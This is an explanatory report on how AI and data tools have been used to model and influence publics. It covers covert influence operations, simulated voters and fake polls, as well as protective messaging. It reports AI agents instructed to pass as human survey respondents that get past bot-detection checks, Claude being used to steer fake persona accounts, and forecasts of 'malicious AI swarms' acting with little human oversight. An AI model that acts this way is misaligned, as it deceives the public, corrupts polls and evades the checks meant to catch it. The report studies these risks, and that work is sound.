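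The company claimed in its marketing material to have 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, seized the company's equipment and reported her conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. She thought the figure was probably exaggerated, and found that most of the company's methods were standard ones using widely available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anybody else. Some of its staff doubted the models and worried about the gap between what the company told clients and what it could do. The Commissioner found that the company had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum, beyond some early work on membership data from the UK Independence Party.

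This is strong evidence about the company's methods, because the Commissioner's staff could read its files and internal messages. But they were investigating the use of personal data and did not try to measure whether any advertisement changed a vote. There is little reason to expect a large effect, since the evidence that matching advertisements to personality works is weak even when the personality data are accurate, and Cambridge Analytica's were inaccurate. People's data were misused whether or not this won any votes, and the Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 for its part.

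### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed hundreds of people to pose as Americans online. It did not need a population model to find out what divided Americans. According to the US indictment of February 2018, two employees travelled through several American states in 2014 to gather information. Others, posing as Americans, learned from a real political activist that they should focus on "purple" states, where the parties are evenly matched. Staff also tracked how many likes and comments their posts received.

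The agency then took both sides of existing arguments. In May 2016 one of its Facebook pages, posing as a group of Texan patriots, called a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Another of its pages, posing as a Muslim group, called a rally at the same place and time. The agency spent about $200 promoting the two events, and dozens of real people turned up and shouted at each other across the street.

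Facebook estimated that the agency's posts might have reached 126 million Americans, but that figure doesn't measure whether the posts influenced them. Gregory Eady and colleagues looked for such influence on Twitter in a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*. They had surveyed nearly 1,500 American users during the 2016 campaign and could see which posts had appeared in the feeds of the accounts these users followed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

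The pattern of exposure helps explain this. In the last month of the campaign, users could have seen about four posts a day on average from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats and independents. Most of the agency's Twitter posts therefore reached people who had already made up their minds. An earlier study by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 Twitter users in late 2017 and also found no substantial effect from interacting with the agency's accounts.

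Critics of the 2023 study object that it covered only Twitter, while the agency was also very active on Facebook and Instagram. It also did not cover the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked, which newspapers reported on for weeks. Exposure to the posts was not random, so people who saw many of them may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The sample was also too small to detect a shift of a few tenths of a point in the whole population, and most of the exposure fell on about 15 of the 1,500 participants. The study makes a large effect through Twitter unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one, or an effect like the confrontation in Houston, where a few dozen people acted on views they already held.

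### GoLaxy

GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, comes closer than any of these to modelling a public to influence it. The evidence is 399 pages of its internal documents, which Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made public in 2025. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), an employee unhappy about pay and conditions appears to have leaked them. Most are undated, and most of the rest come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are poor evidence of what the company can do with today's language models.

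The fullest account of GoLaxy's work on Taiwan comes from Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, and is reported in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy held about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant of Taiwan, along with files on 170 politicians and records of thousands of religious and civic groups. During one week before the January 2024 election, it tracked 634,448 items of online content. One project was to classify at least 4,000 people in the news as hardline, friendly, swing or neutral. Another was to simulate the preferences, thinking and speech of target audiences, and to create at least 100 artificial characters that could talk to them in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English.

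These last two were plans, and the published accounts contain no test of whether a simulated Taiwanese audience responded like a real one. The rest of the data covers who lives in Taiwan and what people there say online. Like a poll, it could help GoLaxy describe opinion and perhaps find divisions, but it doesn't measure what changes people's minds.

The documents describe GoLaxy's work on three campaigns. During China's Covid lockdowns, the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's policy, but public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon it. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy filtered 180,000 Twitter accounts to find about 3,000 important ones, then spread messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. In December 2023, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. The Democratic Progressive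 Party, which Beijing opposes, kept the presidency but was weaker after the elections, and experts disagree about whether Chinese efforts contributed.

GoLaxy wrote in its documents that its propaganda system, GoPro, had "already produced certain political effects", but gave no measurement of them. Doublethink Lab believes GoLaxy wrote some of the documents to impress the leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state institution that founded the company, who would want to hear that the system worked.

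GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had no bot network, did no psychological profiling, had never worked on Hong Kong or any election, and was an independent business with no ties to the government. The last claim is hard to believe. The documents name a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan as a client, former American officials confirmed GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence, and the company removed references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. Even so, Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

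It is much less clear to what extent the system worked. The documents do not establish that GoPro wrote and distributed targeted propaganda automatically. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the accounts researchers have found are at an early stage, and that fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing. American officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States, although the company had collected information on at least 117 current and former members of Congress.

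Goldstein and Benson draw a more alarming conclusion. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Benson argues that cost, scale and human labour no longer limit propaganda. But GoLaxy's own staff wrote that they still had trouble creating large numbers of convincing fake people without the platforms noticing. Goldstein thinks the real novelty is the ability to tailor messages to each individual. But in the largest experiment on AI persuasion, personalisation added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

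Ohlberg's account of the industry suggests why a company like GoLaxy can prosper without proving that it changes minds. In 2016 the Chinese government made officials at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents", and their careers can suffer if criticism gets out of hand. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices began to buy monitoring services, and GoLaxy is one of many firms that sell them. An official who buys early warnings and friendly comments can show superiors that he responded, even if no one was persuaded. Ohlberg adds that products designed for China may work less well abroad, where customers cannot also have the criticism deleted.

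### Operations that AI companies have caught

When people use a commercial language model for propaganda, the company that runs it can sometimes see what they asked for. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, from January 2025, describes propagandists using its Gemini model for research, writing, translation and advice on reaching more people. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of this use. Most of it was work that a writer or translator would otherwise have done.

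A few operations also studied their audience. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, probably in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales pitches for a monitoring tool. The users said the tool collected posts about protests in Western countries and passed reports on them to the Chinese authorities. In June 2025 OpenAI described a marketing company in the Philippines that had used ChatGPT to analyse political posts, suggest themes for replies and write large numbers of short comments supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The company used the same model to analyse posts and write comments, but not to predict how people would react.

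Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*, from April 2025, describes a business that ran more than 100 fake accounts for several paying clients. The business used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a real person's post, based on the account's assigned political persona. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their content went viral. OpenAI likewise found that most operations in its reports attracted few real readers.

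A later OpenAI report describes a much larger organisation. A user who seemed to be linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit internal reports about covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. The campaigns used thousands of fake accounts and at least hundreds of staff, and one internal report mentioned 300 operators in a single province. The operators also ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers to write posts and monitor and profile their targets.

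These reports must be incomplete. OpenAI learned of the operation because one participant used ChatGPT for paperwork, but much of the profiling took place on models that no outside company could observe. Careful operators are the least likely to appear in a report. The companies also measure an operation's success mainly by likes, shares and views, which are easy to count but don't show whether anyone changed their mind. And they have an interest in reporting that they caught an operation before it did much harm.

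### Simulated voters in lawful campaigns

Campaigns and companies can openly test messages on simulated voters. During the 2024 British general election, the polling company Ipsos had five AI personas read news summaries, manifestos and statements from local candidates. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that after reading the candidates' statements, four of the five preferred a party they had not preferred before. Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* adds that three of the five "voted" for the candidate who won their constituency, and presents this as a sign that the personas mirrored real voting patterns.

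Three out of five is not evidence of that. Many winners that year received less than half of the vote, so most real voters in those places chose somebody else. The reaction to the statements also looks unrealistic. Campaigns change so few votes late in an American general election that four out of five is implausible, even if British voters are easier to persuade. Ipsos itself warned that the personas could not reproduce the complexity of human decisions, and recommended them mainly for early creative work.

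Aaru and Simile sell simulations on a far larger scale, but their accuracy claims mostly concern how well a simulation describes people. A campaign choosing between messages needs evidence that the simulation picks better ones than the campaign's own staff would. It could test this by randomly assigning voters to receive either the simulation's top-ranked message or the staff's choice. Neither company is known to have published such a comparison.

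*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers political parties rules for deciding when to trust simulated focus groups. Parties use real focus groups, which are discussions among six to ten people, both to compare messages and to learn how people make sense of an issue as they talk about it. Novelli and colleagues think no simulation can show how people make sense of an issue, because simulated people are too agreeable, drift out of character and rarely hold unusual views. Under their rules, whether to trust a simulation to compare messages depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

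| Use of the result | Least that a party should rely on |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | A language model playing voters, with or without real data |
| Limited decisions that are easy to reverse | Simulated voters built from real data, preferably checked with people |
| Paid advertising or targeting | Simulated voters checked with people, then a test on real voters before launch |
| Learning how people understand an issue | A human focus group, whatever the stakes |

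In their example, a party is choosing among three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters show little interest in the third and find the first engaging but not entirely credible. The party uses these results only to narrow the choice, then holds three focus groups with real swing voters before investing in a message.

The rules rate simulations as more trustworthy when they are built from better data about real voters, but even Park and colleagues' most detailed digital twins greatly exaggerated experimental effects. A party could pay for an excellent description of its voters and still choose the wrong message. Novelli and colleagues' last safeguard, a test on real voters, therefore matters more than the quality of the simulation.

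Simulations also make it easier for a party to fool itself. A faction that dislikes one result can rerun the simulation with different settings until it gets the answer it wants, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". Repeating human focus groups this way would take weeks and a lot of money. Novelli and colleagues also worry that strategists who always choose the faster method will lose the ability to interpret real conversations, for example to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. Claudio Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a decision such as whether to enter an alliance should never rest on a simulated group.

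Some people in the campaign business agree. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate and gets a convincing answer within minutes. The answer may be right, but it didn't come from voters. Porter thinks plausible answers would do more damage than absurd ones, which nobody would act on.

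### What AI has made cheaper

From Simulmatics to GoLaxy, the boldest claims came from people with something to sell, and their opponents often had reasons to repeat them. A defeated party may prefer to blame a secret machine rather than its own candidate, and frightening stories attract readers and research money. In *SimPolitics*, a history of American attempts to solve politics with computers, McKelvey (2026) advises readers to ask how each new tool differs from the last one with the same name.

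Of the covert operations described here, researchers have seriously tested only the Internet Research Agency's for an effect on opinions, and they found none. No one has adequately measured the effects of the others. That is a reason to doubt the boasts, but it does not prove that the operations failed. If GoLaxy had shifted Taiwanese opinion by 0.2 points, the published evidence would look the same.

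The work now takes much less time and labour. Simulmatics' staff spent months putting old surveys on punched cards, and the computer then took about 40 minutes to answer a question. A language model can answer within seconds, on almost any subject. The Internet Research Agency needed rooms full of people to write posts, sometimes in clumsy English, whereas a model can write them fluently in dozens of languages. Ohlberg thinks this matters particularly for China, whose operators have been short of skilled staff with foreign languages. Models can also read millions of posts and summarise what people are arguing about, which once took teams of analysts.

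Building accounts that real people trust and follow has not become cheap to the same degree. This may be why the Chinese operation that OpenAI described still employed hundreds of people. Finding out whether a message worked has not become as cheap either. An operator with 100 fluent posts and a model's ranking of them still has to test on real people whether they work, and most of the operators in this record seem to have counted likes instead.

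## How can these models harm collective judgement without persuading anyone?

A campaign can mislead the town about what its residents think of the wind farm without changing anyone's mind about it. Suppose 50 voters discuss the plan on a local forum, 30 for it and 20 against, which matches opinion in the town. An opponent adds 40 artificial accounts that all attack the plan. Support on the forum now appears to be 33 per cent. If ten supporters decide they must be in the minority and stop posting, it appears to be 25 per cent. All 600 supporters in the town still want the wind farm, but the council may drop it, and many of them would then believe the council had listened to the public.

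This false appearance of wide agreement is called synthetic consensus. Models can also distort a society's picture of itself by making people's mistakes more alike, making its polls less accurate, and giving its leaders a simulated public to consult instead of the real one.

### A feigned majority

In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and 21 colleagues gave the fullest argument that AI will make fake majorities common. They warn of "malicious AI swarms", which they define as sets of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal across several platforms with little human oversight. The accounts vary their wording and adjust to people's reactions. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same scripts, which helped platforms spot them. Accounts in a swarm could hold conversations and stay in a community for months.

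People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. A swarm of AI-run accounts could post the same view in groups that rarely interact, making it seem widely shared. Readers would treat each account as independent evidence and repeat the view, so real people would also be spreading it.

Schroeder and colleagues expect further harm to follow. A swarm could tell each group a different story, which would make it harder for the groups to agree on anything. It could harass politicians and journalists until they withdrew from public life, and fill the web with text that later models would be trained on. People who suspect that any stranger online may be a machine might retreat to private groups or listen only to famous people. In the extreme case, manufactured doubts about courts and electoral commissions could make voters willing to accept a postponed election.

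Only part of this has happened.

| Part of the argument | Documented | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing text | Models cheaply write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than people's own | |
| Changing beliefs | Models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Swarms gradually shift whole communities |
| Coordination | Businesses and states run networks of fake accounts, some with AI help | Thousands of AI accounts coordinate and improve themselves |
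| Feigned majorities | People are influenced by what others seem to think | A swarm creates an apparent majority across rival groups |
| Spoiled training data | The pro-Russian "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit | Later models repeat the stories as fact |
| Damaged institutions | Deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries) appeared in several 2024 election campaigns | Critics fall silent and voters accept emergency rule |

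Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional and say that platform design and a return to accountable journalism could limit them. In an earlier draft, they made the bolder claim that an illusion of majority agreement could form "within days", a phrase missing from the published article. In that draft, they also conceded that field experiments on online manipulation find modest changes in attitudes, if any.

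There is good experimental evidence that an anonymous signal can start a real trend, at least where joining in takes one click. Lev Muchnik and colleagues (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake positive vote. Later readers, who could not know where the vote came from, raised the final ratings of these comments to an average of 25 per cent above those of untouched comments. A fake negative vote had no such lasting effect, because readers corrected it.

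The evidence on Russia's Internet Research Agency points the other way. Schroeder and colleagues accept that its 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and suggest that AI can overcome the cost and slowness of human operators. But the campaign's main problem was probably its narrow audience. Its posts mostly reached a small group of strong partisans, and making them cheaper would not by itself have widened that audience. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency wanted to spread distrust. That may be true, but it makes the threat harder to disprove, since even a failed campaign could count as a success if its exposure spread distrust.

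### What a thousand voices are worth

A crowd judges well only if its members make different mistakes, as the people who guessed the weight of the ox did. A short formula shows how much it loses when their mistakes are alike. Suppose *n* people have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two of them have an average correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). The variance of the group's average, meaning its expected squared error, is

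*variance of the average = (variance of one guess ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

When the guesses are independent, ρ is 0 and the last factor is 1. Dividing the variance of one guess by the variance of the average gives the number of independent people who would do equally well:

*effective number of voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

| People in the crowd | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
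| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

When the correlation between people's errors is 0.05, knowing one person's error barely helps predict another's. Yet that correlation reduces a crowd of 1,000 to the equivalent of about 20 independent people. Adding another 999,000 people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 20 here.

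Fake accounts do this damage in two ways. Suppose 100 independent residents estimate what the wind farm will cost, and one operator posts the same estimate from 900 accounts. A reader who weights every account equally gives the operator 90 per cent of the weight. The average is then about as reliable as 1.2 independent estimates, even if the operator's estimate is honest. The accounts also influence the residents. If they raise the correlation between the errors of 1,000 real people from 0.01 to 0.05, the average of those people's estimates becomes about as reliable as 20 independent estimates instead of 91, although no single person may have changed their estimate by much.

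Simulated respondents have the same weakness because they share one model. If that model is typically off by 8 points on questions that split the public 60 to 40, the correlation between two simulated people's errors is only about 0.027, so they can disagree often enough to look like a varied public. But however many of them are polled, the estimate will be no more accurate than one from about 38 randomly chosen people.

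This is one reason the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne excludes simulated surveys from its averages. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) argues that different companies' simulations probably share mistakes too, because they draw on similar text, similar assumptions about demographic groups and sometimes earlier polls. Averaging ten of them would then remove much less error than averaging ten independent polls.

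Shared influence isn't always bad, since people who read the same accurate report will be right together. But a tool that improves each person's judgement can make a large society's judgement worse. Suppose everyone consults the same good chatbot, which halves their typical error but raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.05. The collective judgement of a committee of ten would then be as good as that of about 28 independent people without the chatbot, but the judgement of a public of 1,000 would be only as good as that of about 79.

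### False answers in real surveys

People usually learn what their society thinks from polls, and many polls now use paid respondents who sign up online. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether an AI agent could pass as one of these respondents. The agent was given an invented person's age, education and income, and a memory of its earlier answers. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts at the questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. When instructed to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

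An instruction to favour the Republicans raised the agent's support for their 2028 presidential candidate from 38 to 97 per cent, without noticeably changing its stated party affiliation. Westwood then calculated that 10 to 52 such answers per poll would have put the other candidate ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents.

So few false answers are enough because each one adds a vote to one side and none to the other. Thirty of them in a tied poll of 1,500 produce a lead of about 2 points. Changing public opinion enough to produce the same lead in the election is much harder, because a campaign would have to convert 1 per cent of all voters, and most contact late in a general election achieves far less.

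Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood showed only that an agent can finish a survey once given the link. A real attacker would also have to join a panel, build a believable history there and get past the checks that compare behaviour across surveys. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One author works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. The objection is still good, and Westwood accepts that an attacker would need accounts that pollsters happened to select.

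Ordinary AI agents may also refuse to cheat. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that web-browsing agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that were not meant for them. Westwood's agent lied because it had been instructed to answer as a human.

The best estimate of how often this happens comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, then kept the five that people rarely failed but ordinary AI agents often failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of those five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate is not clearly different from the in-person rate. Some of those who failed online may have been people who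 looked up answers or pasted in text.

In an earlier study, funded by Prolific, fewer than 1 per cent of answers from 12 companies looked machine-written, compared with 16 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Mechanical Turk did by far the worst in both studies, although they used different tests and samples.

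Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and it was never caught. Each completed survey cost $6.23, while participants earned $1. They reasonably conclude that nobody could make money this way, but someone who wants to falsify a poll doesn't need to. At that price, 52 false answers would cost about $324, so the main obstacle is getting 52 accounts into the sample.

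For now, people are probably a bigger source of false answers than AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up online. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18 per cent claimed this or something equally unlikely, such as using a social network that Pew had invented. Only 1 per cent of written answers looked AI-written, although some AI answers may have gone unnoticed and the survey dates from November 2024. Trap questions and automatic screening removed some of the bad answers, while matching people to voter records mostly removed good ones.

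People who cheat on surveys tend to say yes to everything, which distorts estimates of rare views far more than estimates of common ones. In Pew's survey, 7 per cent answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions. If 7 per cent of a sample always says yes, a policy with 60 per cent support will appear to have 63 per cent. But if 2 per cent of the public supports political violence, the survey will show 9 per cent. People could come to believe that political violence has more than four times as much support as it does. AI agents that also tended to say yes would add to the error.

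Pollsters who choose people at random from a list of home addresses largely avoid the problem. In the Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, while a member of Pew's own panel who let AI answer would earn about $22.

### Polls without people

Simulated survey results can also reach the public as polls. FiftyPlusOne reports that in March 2026 the news site Axios covered a survey in which 88 per cent of Americans called maternal mortality a serious problem. Aaru had simulated every respondent. This was disclosed at the bottom of the survey's release, but Axios's article looked like its coverage of any other poll. FiftyPlusOne found another simulated "poll" the same month, from the Public Sentiment Institute.

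In the best-documented false polls of the 2026 American campaigns, two firms, Median Strategies and Wedgewood Polls, published invented numbers. Both called this an experiment after they were exposed. Neither appears to have used simulated voters, but both cases show the effect simulated numbers could have once people take them for a poll.

Median's poll of the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley. Crowley won by half a point, according to Neal Rothschild's *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Another Median poll had Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, leading by about 12 points, and her campaign shared it as a sign of momentum. The main poll aggregators had already excluded Median's polls. They had asked who ran the firm and how it worked but received no reply, according to ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious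 company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026).

Wedgewood did reply, and its numbers spread much further. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) reports that the firm named two staff, one of whom had real polling experience. It also collected donations and handed over raw data that turned out to be fraudulent. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the New York Times cited around 15 of its polls between June and October before removing them. The false numbers also appeared in AI search and chatbot answers about 15 races (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*). Probably not many voters saw them there, because few Americans asked chatbots about the election.

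A false poll can hurt a candidate without changing any voter's opinion of her. If the poll shows her with no chance of winning, donors leave, and her campaign weakens as a result. Shmilovitz (2026), in *'It killed us'*, reports that a Senate candidate in Michigan blamed Wedgewood's poll numbers for driving away donors and contributing to her withdrawal. Only she and her donors can know how much the numbers mattered, and losing candidates have reason to blame a fake poll.

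Wedgewood was exposed after its raw data was examined. A forger could use a language model to produce more convincing data, in which each invented person's answers are consistent with one another. Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage gap shows that simulated people combine opinions in ways that real people do not. Careful analysts might therefore still notice the forgery, but most journalists never see a pollster's raw data.

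Exposing false polls also does harm, because it gives anyone who dislikes a genuine poll a better excuse to ignore it. *Who Answered This Survey?*, an essay on AI in opinion research, cites a Verasight poll from March 2026 in which 80 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned that bots answer surveys used for public decisions. (In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 8.6 per cent of Verasight's own respondents failed.) People who stop believing polls still form a view of what others think, but they rely more on what they can see for themselves, such as the posts in their feeds, which are easier to fake than a good poll.

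### Leaders who consult a simulation

Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, worries about politicians who ask a model what voters want. Political leaders strongly influence what the public thinks about. If they get their idea of the public from AI and repeat it in speeches, she told Karpas, they create a shared reality with "artificiality" at its core.

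The simulation could then seem to become more accurate. Suppose a model puts support for the wind farm at 68 per cent when it is really 60, and the newspaper prints the figure every month. If residents adjust to what they take to be the general view, and each report closes a tenth of the remaining gap between actual and reported support, actual support will reach about 65 per cent after ten months. The error will have shrunk from 8 points to about 3 without any improvement in the model. The one-tenth is invented, and some people might react against a reported majority instead of joining it. But a company that checked its simulation only at the end of the ten months could not tell a good forecast from one that had influenced the result.

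Errors about groups may matter more than errors about totals. Pew found that digital twins exaggerate the differences between groups, and people already do this too. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood (2018) found that Americans thought 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was about 6 per cent. Americans also thought 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 per cent did. People who learned the true figures saw the other party's supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them.

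A simulated poll that exaggerates the same differences could have the opposite effect. A reader who suspects that all her opponents are extremists would see a number that seemed to confirm it, and a politician who believed the number would have less reason to look for a compromise. Pew and the academic teams measured how far simulated answers were from real ones, but not how such figures affect the people who read them. An experimenter could test this by showing some people a real poll and others a simulated one, then asking both groups what they believe about their opponents. Simulations that estimate probabilities often make groups look too similar instead, and leaders who relied on one of those might overlook a real conflict until it became hard to settle.

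Simulation also changes who knows what, because a private simulation informs only its owner, while a published poll informs the government, its opponents and voters at the same time. Suppose most citizens privately oppose a government, but each thinks few others do. A government that learns this from a simulation can keep them from finding out by discouraging independent polls and filling the internet with praise. In Granovetter's terms, people's thresholds stay the same, but they never see that enough others are willing to join.

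So far the advantage comes more from data than from models. GoLaxy held records on nearly every inhabitant of Taiwan, but the leaked documents contain no evidence that its simulated Taiwanese responded like real ones. Large platforms and AI companies are in a stronger position, because they can see what millions of people write and can test messages on enough users to detect very small effects. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments, even if they buy the same language model. The owner of private knowledge can also be badly wrong, and secrecy keeps anyone else from pointing out the mistake.

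### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that earlier alarms about AI in elections were too strong. Commentators warned of a flood of deepfakes before the many national elections of 2024. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the largest of those elections. Meta had an interest in a reassuring figure, but no one has shown that AI decided a major election that year. The figure is weaker evidence about fake crowds, because fact-checkers rate false claims, and an artificial account that writes "I'm against the wind farm too" gives them no claim to rate.

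Sceptics also argue that people don't treat every voice equally. A resident who hears from 40 strangers that the wind farm is a bad idea may give them less weight than one neighbour she trusts. This probably does limit what fake accounts can achieve, and may partly explain why the Russian posts of 2016 had no measurable effect. But platforms and officials can have less reason to discount strangers, or less ability to. Neal Rothschild describes marketers who pay networks of accounts to create a buzz around songs and films so that platforms' algorithms show them to real people. A council officer who counts the emails for and against a plan may not know any of the senders.

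Discounting what strangers say also doesn't correct people's estimate of public opinion if they can't tell which strangers are real. In the town's forum, a reader who gave every account half its usual weight would still see 33 per cent support for the wind farm, though she would be less sure of it. She would also be discounting the 50 real residents along with the 40 false ones, which most hurts residents who have no other way to be heard.

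## Can the same models help a society defend itself?

A model that helps a propagandist decide which rumour to spread can also help a health agency decide which one to answer first. Both forecasts need the same evidence, and a message meant to protect people can still do harm.

### Choosing protective messages

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of messages against political division. The researchers put out an open call and received 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries. With the help of 29 experts, they chose 25 to test on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. They measured each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100 and questioned some participants again two weeks later.

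| Outcome | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility towards the other party | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points | 53% |

A video of British people bonding with political opponents reduced hostility most. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when participants saw survey figures showing that few of their opponents supported such practices.

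If a third of the effect remained after two weeks, reaching 30 per cent of partisans with the best treatment for hostility would lower the national average by about 1 point at that time. Hostility rose by about 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016, so the campaign would offset less than two years of the increase.

Four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, even though three of them reduced hostility. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed made people less supportive of undemocratic practices but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points. An agency that measured only the outcome it wanted to improve could have approved the video and those three treatments.

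Experts overestimated how closely the outcomes were connected. Voelkel and colleagues asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners to forecast the results. Both groups expected treatments that reduced hostility to reduce support for violence too, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two effects, but the actual correlation was −0.02. A language model trained on experts' writing may well make the same mistake. Ashokkumar and colleagues found GPT-4 about as accurate as pooled experts across 15 megastudies, but matching the experts is less reassuring when their theory is wrong.

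Imperfect forecasts can still help choose a treatment for a single outcome. The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.0 points and the best reduced it by 10.5, a difference of 5.5. If a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, the treatment it ranked first would be expected to achieve the average reduction plus about 0.3 of that difference, or 6.7 points.

The danger is that a model may wrongly predict that a message will work. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a model replace emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, with milder ones. Conservatives simulated by each of six OpenAI models trusted the new headlines more, but 179 real Republicans did not. A second version changed how each headline framed the issue, and real conservatives did find it more trustworthy. Three of the models wrongly predicted that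 liberals would react against this version, and all six wrongly predicted that it would work best on people who identified strongly with their party. A newsroom relying on the simulation would have adopted the milder wording and might have rejected the new framing.

After a trial, models may also make the estimate more precise by accounting for some of the variation between participants. In the Swedish vaccination experiment, Batistoni and colleagues improved precision by up to 15 per cent this way. An ordinary regression on the same survey answers did about as well.

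### Early warning

A warning system would have to detect a harmful idea before people acted on it. Scientific American's *AI Tool Predicts Whether Online Health Misinformation Will Cause Real-World Harm* says that the wording of Reddit posts predicted people's refusal of COVID vaccines, but the underlying research supports a much weaker claim.

Ding, Carik and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Prompt-Based Large Language Models*, collected 79,680 posts from 20 banned Reddit forums that opposed COVID health measures. GPT-4 picked out posts that linked a cause to an effect, such as an injection to feeling ill, and reduced each to its basic meaning, or "gist". The researchers sorted the gists into five topics and counted them by day. They then ran Granger tests, which check whether a series can be predicted better from its own past values and another series' past values together than from its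 own alone.

The number of vaccine gists helped to predict the number of vaccinations four days later, and vaccinations helped to predict gists two weeks later. The outcome was doses given rather than refusals, and its reported correlation with gists was positive, at 0.41, so more argument against vaccines went with more vaccination. Ding and colleagues suggest that requirements to get vaccinated for work or travel may have provoked sceptics to argue harder. If so, an official who took the posts as a sign of falling demand would have misread them.

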